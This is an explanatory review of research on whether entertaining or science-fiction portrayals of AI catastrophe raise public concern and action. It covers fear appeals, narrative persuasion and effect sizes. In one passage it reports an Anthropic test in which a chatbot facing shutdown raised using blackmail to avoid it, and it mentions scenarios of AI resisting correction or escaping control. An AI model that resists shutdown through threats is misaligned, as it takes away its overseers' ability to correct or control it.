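# Entertaining and science-fiction portrayals of AI catastrophe: their effect on public concern and action

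## The question, and how an effect on an audience is measured

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers count advanced AI as one. They argue that companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly every task, that nobody has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and that a system with other goals could resist correction and end up killing or ruling people. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Experts disagree about the size of the risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in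 *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

Most people meet that argument in a cinema, on YouTube or in a comedy sketch, rather than in a technical paper. Entertainment framing means presenting a real danger in a form meant to be enjoyed, such as fiction, comedy, suspense or spectacle. Does this framing raise or lower concern about AI, and does concern lead people to act? Concern here means how worried people say they are about a danger, not how likely they think it is. Very few researchers have given one group an entertaining AI warning and another group a sober version of the same warning, so much of the answer has to be inferred from studies of other dangers,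 such as disease, nuclear war and climate change.

### The formats

Feature films are the best-known portrayals of AI catastrophe. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) lists *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a ship's computer starts killing the astronauts, *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, and *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer starts one. It also lists *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a cartoon comedy about a family on a road trip during a robot takeover. Documentaries such as *The AI Doc* (2026) use interviews with experts instead of a plot.

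Written scenarios fall somewhere between forecast and fiction. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes step by step how AI could escape human control. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours then made it into a video for its YouTube channel, AI in Context. When Chana and Aric of 80,000 Hours introduced the channel in a post, one commenter who had already read the scenario reported feeling more emotion while watching the video.

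Comedy can mock the person who warns of a danger rather than the danger itself. In September 2026 the American sketch show *Saturday Night Live* parodied Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has often warned about the technology his company builds. *SNL Roasts Anthropic’s Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler* (Strange, 2026) describes how Amodei begs the public to stop his AI while an evil inner voice tells him to lie. Strange takes the sketch as a sign that the public no longer believes the companies' warnings. But a script is evidence about its writers, and viewers may have drawn any conclusion from it.

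News reports borrow their pictures from films. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large dangers. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Javorsky recalls that every early article on the institute's AI work "had a Terminator in it", and objects that real systems have no malevolence. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether the comparison does harm.

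### Two expectations

Campaigners who pay for videos about AI catastrophe hope mainly to reach a large audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) gives figures from ControlAI, a British nonprofit. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Some of this gap, perhaps most, reflects the audiences those creators already had rather than the form of the videos.

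They also hope to make an abstract danger vivid. Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the research group Palisade, told a gathering of video makers in Berkeley that the field's technical vocabulary means nothing to outsiders, but that strangers listen when he tells them he thinks everyone might die. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, has moved from industry news to narrative videos about AI takeover because such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Stories occasionally reach people with power. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* the week it came out and asked military leaders how realistic it was, and ABC News credits their answer with leading to early security measures for government computers. Few viewers can get an answer from military leaders, so the case is weak evidence about audiences in general.

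The rival expectation is that the qualities that attract an audience also weaken the warning. Viewers may dismiss the message as unserious because it comes in a joke or a film, which is called message discounting. Spectacle may amuse people or, after enough repetition, numb them. A story in which nobody can beat the machines may frighten people but take away their sense of efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out, alone or with others. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, has complained, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." His complaint could apply equally well to an audience that took the film for an action picture or to one that believed the warning but saw nothing to do about it.

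Fiction could also raise fear and discredit it at the same time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records two speakers' view that a century of robot-takeover stories has taught the public to see a takeover as the natural next step. On that view, public fear of AI reflects culture rather than an assessment of the danger, so a critic can dismiss it.

The Future of Life Institute has funded work based on both expectations. It has paid for 30 projects to make AI safety content for online audiences, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and has sponsored contests for hopeful fiction about AI, because Javorsky wants stories that steer people away from the Terminator. The balance between the two effects may also change over time, since viewers may find it harder to dismiss a film as fantasy as real systems come to resemble the ones on screen. *Cineplexity*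 (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), an NPR radio segment on killer-AI films, presents these old fictions as feeling "more real than ever". If that is right, an audience study from the 1980s or even from 2020 may understate the effect the same film has now.

### What "works" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for different results. A message can "work" on any of the following.

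| Outcome | What a researcher records |
|---|---|
| Attention | How many people watch, for how long, and what they remember |
| Felt emotion | How frightened, sad, amused or hopeful people say they feel |
| Judged probability | What chance people give to a catastrophe |
| Concern | How worried people say they are |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks when people name or order the problems that matter to them |
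| Policy support | Whether people favour a particular law, treaty or pause |
| Stated intention | Whether people say they will donate, share something or write to a politician |
| Observed behaviour | Whether they do it |

Attention is the easiest of these to count, but also the easiest to misread. Spartz made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot, faced with a shutdown, raised the possibility of using blackmail to avoid it. The video flopped, so he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it went on to get 10 million views. The new title probably attracted the clicks, but the view count doesn't measure belief, because it includes every view, whether the viewer came away alarmed or laughed and scrolled on.

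People's concern about a catastrophe also doesn't always match how probable they think it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may worry about it a great deal because of what is at stake, while someone who puts it at 50% may worry little. Salience, or how much a risk stands out among other worries, is a separate measure. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, says its own research found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The two results need not conflict, since people can agree that a risk matters without weighing it against other risks, as they must when ranking them.

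Measured effects differ most between what people say and what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles on fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to frighten people into a recommended response. The messages had more effect on how people processed information and on their attitudes than on their intentions. The only study that measured behaviour compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got the vaccine.

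A message can raise one outcome and lower another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions about climate change or to a control group that read a literary passage. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a task that paid for tree planting. Participants searched up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and each page they finished paid for one tree. Judged by sharing alone, the most effective intervention was the one meant to stir up negative emotion, which raised sharing by 12.1%, but it also appeared to reduce tree planting.

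Limited time may explain part of the drop in tree planting. The interventions that lowered planting also took the longest to complete, and people will spend only so long on a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, some interventions still reduced planting, while five others now increased it. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from gloom and how much from a shortage of time.

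### Effect size

The outcomes in that trial come in units that do not compare: a yes-or-no choice for sharing, a score from 0 to 100 for belief, a count of pages for trees. To put results on a common footing, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The result is the effect size, d:

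d = (average of the exposed group − average of the unexposed group) / standard deviation

WISE's *Effect Sizes Review*, a university teaching page, gives the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough guide: an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium, and 0.8 or above is large.

The average effect in research on fear appeals is about d = 0.27. For example, if people who have not seen a film about AI catastrophe average 50 on a 100-point scale of concern, with a standard deviation of 20, an effect of this size means that people who have seen it average 50 + 0.27 × 20, or 55.4. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the average viewer is more concerned than 50% of non-viewers when the film has no effect, and more concerned than about 61% when d = 0.27. Statisticians call this percentage U3, and *Benchmarks*, a guide to interpreting effect sizes, recommends it along with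 the difference in raw units, here 5.4 points.

On the same assumptions, the two groups overlap by about 89%. A randomly chosen person from the exposed group would be more worried than one from the other group about 58% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. The shift looks larger further up the scale, where the share of people scoring above 70 rises from about 16% to 23%. If only the very worried ever act, a small change in the average could matter a good deal, but whether worry leads to action at all is half of the question. A small d can also matter for other reasons. WISE gives the example of aspirin, which has an important effect on heart attacks with an effect size below 0.10.

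### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the message. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce comes from the message. No other design supports a causal claim so well. Experiments have a weakness, though, because people usually watch or read something they did not choose, once, and answer questions minutes later. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked participants about AI before and after they read passages that tested the effect of describing AI systems in human terms. Any immediate effects were modest, but the study raises the possibility that smaller ones build up when people meet such language repeatedly. A single session could miss the same kind of build-up from robot films. Hardly anyone reaches adulthood without seeing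 such films, so an unexposed comparison group is also hard to find.

A before-and-after study measures the same people twice, often around a real event and with no comparison group. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote and whose title states its thesis. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average probability they gave to extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This rise could have several causes. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel pressure to report one. People who choose to attend such a talk also already differ from those who do not. This audience began with a median answer of around 50%, ten times the figure from AI researchers in 2023, so its response is a poor guide to how a random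 sample of the public would react.

A cross-sectional survey collects answers from many people at one point in time. With a good sample, it shows how common a view is and whether people who watch a lot of science fiction worry more about AI than people who watch little. It cannot show what causes any difference between the two groups, because the films may make people worry, worried people may seek out the films, or an interest in technology may lead to both the viewing and the worry.

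A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes from many studies. It gives a steadier estimate than any single study and can show under what conditions an effect grows or shrinks. Its estimate will be too high if studies that found no effect stayed unpublished. It also can't make up for what the original researchers left out, including outcomes they rarely measured. Only one of the 54 vaccination articles, a study of a flipchart, measured behaviour.

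## Fear appeals: what the meta-analyses found

Psychologists have been testing frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about topics such as smoking, disease and dangerous driving. These studies show how much deliberately raised fear influences people, and under what conditions. Few of the messages were entertainment, so the studies provide little evidence about what jokes or suspense add. The comparison with films is also imperfect because a fear appeal pairs a threat with a recommended response, which most films about AI catastrophe lack.

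### From fear to action or denial

The most common account of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people make two judgements in turn. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, describes the first as a judgement of how severe the threat is and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

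The second judgement determines what people do with the fear. They try to control the danger if they see a workable response, and try to control the fear itself if they don't. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives looking for information and planning to get vaccinated as examples of controlling the danger, and avoiding the subject, playing it down and rejecting the message as examples of controlling the fear.

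A viewer frightened by a convincing video about an AI takeover may write to her representative if she thinks a letter might help. If nothing seems likely to help, she may instead get rid of the fear by deciding that the video was only science fiction. A survey the next day would then record her as unconcerned, just like a viewer who never took the threat seriously. So people may dismiss a film because of fear rather than because of its entertaining form, and researchers can tell the two apart only if they measure fear during or just after viewing.

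Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, involves almost the same judgements but gives fear a smaller part. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes it as an account of the audience's thinking, and credits Witte with bringing fear back into the theory. In Rogers's first version, three beliefs multiply to produce the motivation to protect oneself:

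motivation = severity × likelihood × response efficacy

In Rogers's original formula, motivation is zero if any of the three factors is zero. He later added self-efficacy and the drawbacks of acting. Under the original formula, a film would not motivate a viewer who thinks AI could kill everyone but that no response would work. In Witte's model, the same viewer, once frightened, has a reason to stop believing in the danger, so the film could leave him less concerned than before.

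*The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) cites meta-analyses in which greater threat is associated with more fear, more fear with stronger intentions, and stronger intentions with more action, but finds few studies that test Witte's model as a whole. Effects shrink along a chain like this. If each of the three links were a correlation of 0.5, and nothing else connected threat with action, the correlation between threat and action would be only 0.125 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

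### The average effect

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study was an experiment in which one group received a frightening message and the other received a milder one, a neutral one or none. Most studies measured only one or two of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the paper averaged each study's measures into a single score. The mean effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

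Tannenbaum's doctoral dissertation, which uses the same data, gives 0.27. The figure differs from the article's because the dissertation uses a fixed-effects estimate, which assumes that all the studies measure one true effect and so gives large studies most of the weight. The article uses a random-effects estimate, which allows the true effect to vary between studies. A random-effects estimate suits these studies better, since about 85% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between them rather than chance.

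In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, frightening messages raised fear by one standard deviation (d = 1.00) but changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by much less (d = 0.30). A film that badly frightens its audience may therefore change what they think and do much less than their fear suggests.

*How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* found that experimental messages produced about as much fear as people reported after events such as wars and hurricanes (2.15 and 2.01 on a common scale). Weak fear is therefore a poor explanation for the modest effects, even if ethics committees limit how much researchers can frighten people.

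Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared groups of studies to see when the effect grew or shrank:

| Message or recommended action | Effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Includes no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
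| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |

Messages with an efficacy statement, which could cover either part of efficacy or both, had about twice the effect of messages without one. Messages also had about twice the effect when they recommended an action people need to take only once, such as getting a vaccine, rather than one they must keep up, such as exercise. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so these comparisons cannot prove that the efficacy statement or the type of action made the difference.

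An old theory holds that moderately frightening messages work best because too much fear makes people disengage. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this using the 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones (d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). Making a moderately frightening message more frightening seems to add nothing, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss.

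The article's most quoted conclusion is that there were no identifiable conditions under which fear appeals backfired. This conclusion concerns average effects, and some individual studies found negative ones. One study on safer sex, with 122 young people from high schools and juvenile detention, had an effect of −0.32. Even when the average effect is positive, a minority of people may react against the message.

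### Threat without efficacy

Public bodies and researchers are both divided over fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, believes they don't work. The main scientific challenge to the view that fear appeals work comes from Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*. They argued that most of the research could not test the theory, and kept only studies that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, covering all four combinations of high or low threat with high or low efficacy.

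The meta-analysis included six studies. Threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat, d = 0.71 for efficacy). *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012), which Peters and Kok co-wrote, reports that the effect of threat under low efficacy was negative and narrowly missed statistical significance. Peters and colleagues advise campaigners to use threats only after a pilot study has shown that the message raises efficacy.

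*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), which is older and broader, similarly found that strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most, and that strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions.

Both teams find that fear works better alongside efficacy, and their estimates for that case, 0.43 and 0.31, are fairly close. They differ mainly over fear without efficacy, where Tannenbaum and colleagues find a small benefit and Peters and colleagues find none, or possibly harm. This is partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, which is the hardest of the three to change.

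"Low efficacy" also means different things in the two analyses. In the larger one, the comparison group reads messages without an efficacy statement, but those readers may already have had plenty of efficacy. Most people, for example, know that seat belts work and how to fasten one. In a factorial experiment, by contrast, the low-efficacy group may read that the recommended action is difficult or useless. Peters and colleagues therefore come closer to testing the theory, but they rely on only six studies, so their evidence makes harm plausible without establishing it.

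Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, addressed this second problem. They analysed intentions and behaviour but not attitudes, and recorded whether each message raised efficacy, lowered it or left it out. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, the average effect was 0.31. It was 0.35 for messages stating that the recommended response works and 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Telling people they were able to carry out the response made no detectable difference.

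Frightening messages had a small positive effect (d = 0.17) even in the eight comparisons where people read that the recommended response was both hard and ineffective. This counts against the idea that frightening messages generally do harm unless they offer a workable response. However, Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the effect may have arisen because researchers wrote the frightening messages more persuasively than the comparison messages.

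Bigsby and Albarracín's result on self-efficacy also needs care, because only one of the 84 manuscripts they used varied self-efficacy and response efficacy separately. They also cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues that gives a different impression. In that analysis, interventions that raised people's sense of risk had an effect of 0.98 when they also raised both kinds of efficacy, but 0.38 when they raised only response efficacy. Sheeran and colleagues sorted studies by what people came to believe, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín sorted them by what the message contained, and a message that tells people they can act may not convince them.

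The newest research has not settled whether fear appeals change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 42 articles, most of them published between 2020 and 2024, but the tetanus study is still the only one that measured behaviour.

Defensive reactions do appear in individual experiments, including two by Brown and colleagues described in *Reactions to threatening health messages*. In one, smokers who saw pictures of a gangrenous foot and a cancerous jaw rated their own risk lower than smokers who saw milder pictures. The milder pictures used visual jokes, such as cigarettes arranged as a raised middle finger, so humor may explain part of the difference. In the other experiment, the reaction was clear only among drinkers who had more alcohol problems and a stronger tendency to denial.

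The researchers asked 93 students to predict these results, and the students expected the gruesome booklets to raise people's sense of risk. The researchers then told them the actual results and explained them. A week later, most of the students returned to judge the booklets about the other subject, and their predictions had hardly changed. Makers of frightening videos may predict the effect of their own work just as poorly.

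### Where AI differs from smoking

About 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín concern health, and the effect varies widely by subject. It was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but only 0.06 for the environment, the subject in their data closest to a shared, large-scale danger. The environmental figure is based on just 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included attitudes, found 0.24 for environmental and social topics. Still, the overall average of about 0.3 probably overstates the effect for AI.

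Messages on other subjects can also raise fear a lot with little other effect. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message about driving and feeling afraid. In the 27 driving samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.

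AI films also tend to show in detail how severe a takeover would be, but set it in the future or in an invented world, which gives viewers little reason to feel personally at risk. In the health studies, messages that stressed severity alone had no reliable effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42), but messages that also stressed personal susceptibility did (0.24 to 0.63). By analogy, a realistic scenario set two years from now should affect behaviour more than a war against robots in a distant century, though none of these meta-analyses tested that comparison.

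Pictures and videos had no clear advantage over text either. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 for text and 0.20 for pictures and videos, a difference that could be due to chance. Video may still reach far more people, but these studies are no evidence that it is more persuasive per person.

The largest difference is in efficacy. Smokers can lower their own risk by quitting, but people have no comparable way to protect themselves from an AI catastrophe. The responses that campaigners propose, such as laws, treaties or a pause in development, need many people and several governments. Response efficacy therefore depends on two beliefs: that a treaty would reduce the danger, and that one person's letter would make a treaty more likely. A viewer can accept the first and reasonably doubt the second. That doubt is a serious problem because response efficacy was the only component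 that helped in the analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín.

Collective efficacy, Albert Bandura's term for a group's shared belief that its members can succeed by acting together, may partly fill the gap. Neither of the two large meta-analyses assessed whether messages conveyed it, so the evidence comes mainly from research on protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 182 effects and found that belief in the group's efficacy, a sense of injustice and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect on collective action. Many of the studies measured willingness to take part rather than actual participation.

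*Collective efficacy increases pro-environmental intentions through increasing self-efficacy* (Jugert et al., 2016) reports experiments in which people who came to see their group as effective also felt more capable themselves, and were therefore more willing to act for the environment. An AI warning might therefore be more effective if it showed ordinary people winning a law or a treaty together. Films usually show a different kind of success, as in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, where one family defeats the robots. This is cheering but gives the audience nothing to copy. Confidence in the group could also reduce action if it lets people leave the work to others.

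Fear appeals have worked best when they recommend a one-time act, such as signing a petition, rather than a repeated one, such as campaigning for years. This fits the climate trial by Vlasceanu and colleagues, in which gloomy messages increased sharing on social media, an easy act, but appeared to reduce effort on tree planting, a more demanding one. A frightening film is therefore a more promising way to collect signatures than to recruit activists.

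### Reminders of death

A film about human extinction also reminds viewers that they will die. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, which people hold off by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe two stages. At first, people dispute the information or push it away to avoid thinking about their own death. Later, when they are no longer thinking about death, they hold more strongly to whatever makes them feel valuable.

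If this is right, AI warnings could have a problem that efficacy statements would not solve. An engineer who takes pride in building AI might respond to talk of extinction by becoming more committed to the work. Other viewers might rally behind their country and demand that it win the AI race.

Some experimental evidence supports the theory. *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model* reports an experiment on messages that threatened people with arrest, serious injury or death. Witte's model predicted how people responded to threats of arrest and injury, but their response to the threat of death was better predicted by how much their self-image depended on the behaviour in question.

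The broader record is less favourable. Of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues, 89 involved messages that mentioned death. The theory predicts that these messages should do worse when the recommended action threatens self-esteem, as when people who tan to look attractive are told to stop. For such actions, the effect was −0.11 when the message mentioned death and 0.48 when it did not, a difference in the predicted direction. But these estimates rest on only 18 and 6 samples, and their intervals overlap slightly, between 0.00 and 0.18, so Tannenbaum and colleagues treat them as no different. Tannenbaum's dissertation had counted the prediction as confirmed on a fixed-effects analysis, but the support disappeared in a random-effects analysis, which makes more allowance for differences between studies.

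The results for timing were similarly uncertain. On the day people saw the message, the effect was positive both with a mention of death (0.16) and without one (0.34). The confidence intervals again overlap slightly, so Tannenbaum and colleagues see no difference. Requiring that intervals not overlap is a strict test, so messages that mention death could still have a weaker immediate effect.

Attempts to repeat the theory's basic experiments have raised deeper doubts. In 2010 Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 for the effect of death reminders, but pooling cannot correct for failed experiments that nobody published. Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, therefore had 17 laboratories repeat a well-known 1994 study. In that study, Americans who wrote about their own death then showed a stronger preference for an author who praised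 the United States over one who criticised it. Klein and colleagues found no such effect among 1,550 participants, whether or not the laboratories had followed the original researchers' advice.

Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had tested fewer people than the plan required, and that the effect appeared in a subset that met the requirement and followed the expert advice. Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many rules for which laboratories and participants to include, and most analyses favoured no effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad also failed to find the effect in two experiments in Norway. An extinction film may well make some viewers defensive, but there is better evidence that this happens because they have nothing useful to do than because they are thinking about death.

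## Experiments on stories: immersion, endings and the label "fiction"

The advice in a fear appeal is obvious, so a reader who dislikes it can look for reasons to reject it. A story about the same danger usually gives no advice and makes no open argument. Psychologists who study narrative persuasion, the effect of stories on real-world beliefs, think this makes people less likely to object to a story than to a plain warning. If they are right, a thriller about AI could persuade people who would dispute a report. But viewers know the thriller is invented, and it often ends with the danger over. Either of these could undo the effect.

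### Absorption and counterarguing

The main theory concerns narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a state in which people empathise with the characters, picture the plot vividly and lose track of the world around them.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, suggested three ways that absorption in a story could change beliefs. Absorbed readers may do less counterarguing, the silent raising of objections. A viewer absorbed in a film about an AI takeover, for example, may not ask why nobody unplugs the machine. The events may also feel almost like the reader's own experience. Finally, readers grow attached to the characters, whose beliefs and fates then influence them more.

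Older theories of persuasion predict instead that any effect of fiction will soon fade. According to them, lasting change comes from thinking hard about arguments, which people seldom do when reading a novel.

To measure transportation, Green and Brock wrote 15 statements for readers to rate on a seven-point scale, so total scores can range from 15 to 105. Eleven fit any story, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended". The other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or places. Their main text, "Murder at the Mall", is a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. In a group of 38 students, half read this story and half read a version in which a clown blowing bubbles gives the girl the giggles. Scores averaged 74 for the murder story and 62 for the clown version.

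In three experiments, Green and Brock split readers of the murder story into a more absorbed and a less absorbed half. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and thought more highly of the murdered girl. In one experiment, readers also went back through the text and circled anything that rang false. The less absorbed half averaged 10.5 circles and the more absorbed half 4.1. This fits the idea that absorption reduces counterarguing, but the causation could also run the other way, since a story that rings false is hard to get absorbed in.

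Comparing readers in this way cannot show that absorption changes beliefs, so a fourth experiment varied absorption directly. Students read a short story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice, either normally or while looking for words too hard for a fourth-grader. Those looking for hard words were less absorbed (59 against 64) and agreed less with the story's lessons about loyalty (4.65 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale, d about 0.3). Students who had not read the story averaged 4.50.

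The readers who hunted for words also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock controlled for this, the difference in beliefs remained significant with one of their two measures of understanding but not with the other. Absorption probably changes beliefs, but this experiment is only modest evidence that it does.

Some people are also more easily absorbed in stories than others. Van Laer and colleagues combined 132 effect sizes from 76 articles, and according to a summary on the research blog OnFiction (2014), familiarity with the genre was one of the factors associated with greater transportation. A film about an AI takeover may therefore most affect science-fiction fans, who have already seen many such films.

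### Stories compared with plain messages

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found that stories shifted beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the direction of the story. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, equivalent to effect sizes of about 0.35 to 0.47. The highest correlation, for behaviour, comes from only five studies.

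*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger meta-analysis, pooled 77 experiments, with 24,380 people, on film, television and audio drama only. Most of the experiments compared people who were given a story with people who were given no message or an unrelated one, so they measured the combined effect of the story's content and form. Isolating the effect of form requires comparing a story with a plain message on the same subject. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that did this and measured the effect both immediately and later, on average after two months. The table gives the Rahmani figures in the first column of results and the Oschatz and Marker figures in the other two.

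| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one (d) | Story against a plain message, immediately (d) | Story against a plain message, later (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | not measured | 0.15 |

Compared with no message, a story has about the same effect as an average fear appeal. Its advantage over a plain message is about half that size, and for beliefs it could be due to chance. Rahmani and colleagues also found no significant difference on any outcome in 14 comparisons between stories and plain messages with equivalent content. Much of a story's effect therefore seems to come from its content rather than its narrative form.

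Absorption also explains little of the remaining advantage. In the few studies that measured it, Oschatz and Marker found that stories absorbed people more than plain messages did, but the difference accounted for only about 0.01 of an immediate advantage of 0.14. The estimate is rough because there were so few studies.

It is also unclear whether video persuades better than print. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker found a larger effect for print (0.23) than for audio and video (0.08) immediately after exposure, though the difference could be due to chance.

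The weak result for beliefs matters because the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe is a belief, whereas concern is partly a feeling. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, a meta-analysis of health messages, links statistics with beliefs and attitudes, and stories with intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* that environmental stories raised people's perception of risk and their intention to act. A story about AI might therefore make people more worried and more willing to act, but change their estimate of the probability no more than a page of forecasts would.

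Stories can make people worse at estimating odds. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave participants clues about which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, and asked for a probability of guilt after each clue. Some clues were details of the investigation that pointed to neither suspect, so they should not have changed the estimates. But about 37% of participants tended to return to exactly 50% after such a clue, however strong the earlier evidence. Only 9% did so when the same story replaced those clues with a notice that there was no new information.

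AI thrillers contain many details that are irrelevant to the real risk. If these details also pulled estimates toward 50%, they would raise the estimates of people who think catastrophe unlikely and lower those of people who think it nearly certain. But 50% is a less obvious answer for the chance of extinction than it is when there are two suspects.

Rahmani and colleagues also found that programmes made mainly to entertain had about as much effect as programmes that researchers, charities or governments had designed to persuade. This suggests that an entertaining purpose does not in itself weaken a message, though the two kinds of programme carried different messages. Most of the experiments concerned health or prejudice, and the effects were largest for prejudice. Few measured how much priority people gave an issue, the outcome closest to salience, and the effect there was positive but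 not significant.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract large and varied audiences. If so, campaigners should judge an AI drama mainly by how many people it reaches who would never have watched a lecture.

### The label "fiction"

In all four of their experiments, Green and Brock tested whether the same story persuades people less when they believe it is fiction. Some students read "Murder at the Mall" labelled as a newspaper report, and others read it labelled as a short story from a fiction magazine. In one experiment, a third label presented it as a doctor's dream. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were and almost none to their beliefs.

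However, many students forgot the label or never took it in. In the experiment that included the dream, 91 of about 270 later gave the wrong answer when asked whether the story was true. Across the experiments, the most common mistake was to think that a story labelled as fiction had really happened. Among students who remembered the label correctly, one experiment found that the story had more effect on two of the beliefs when it was labelled as a news report, while another found that it had more effect on one belief when it was labelled as fiction.

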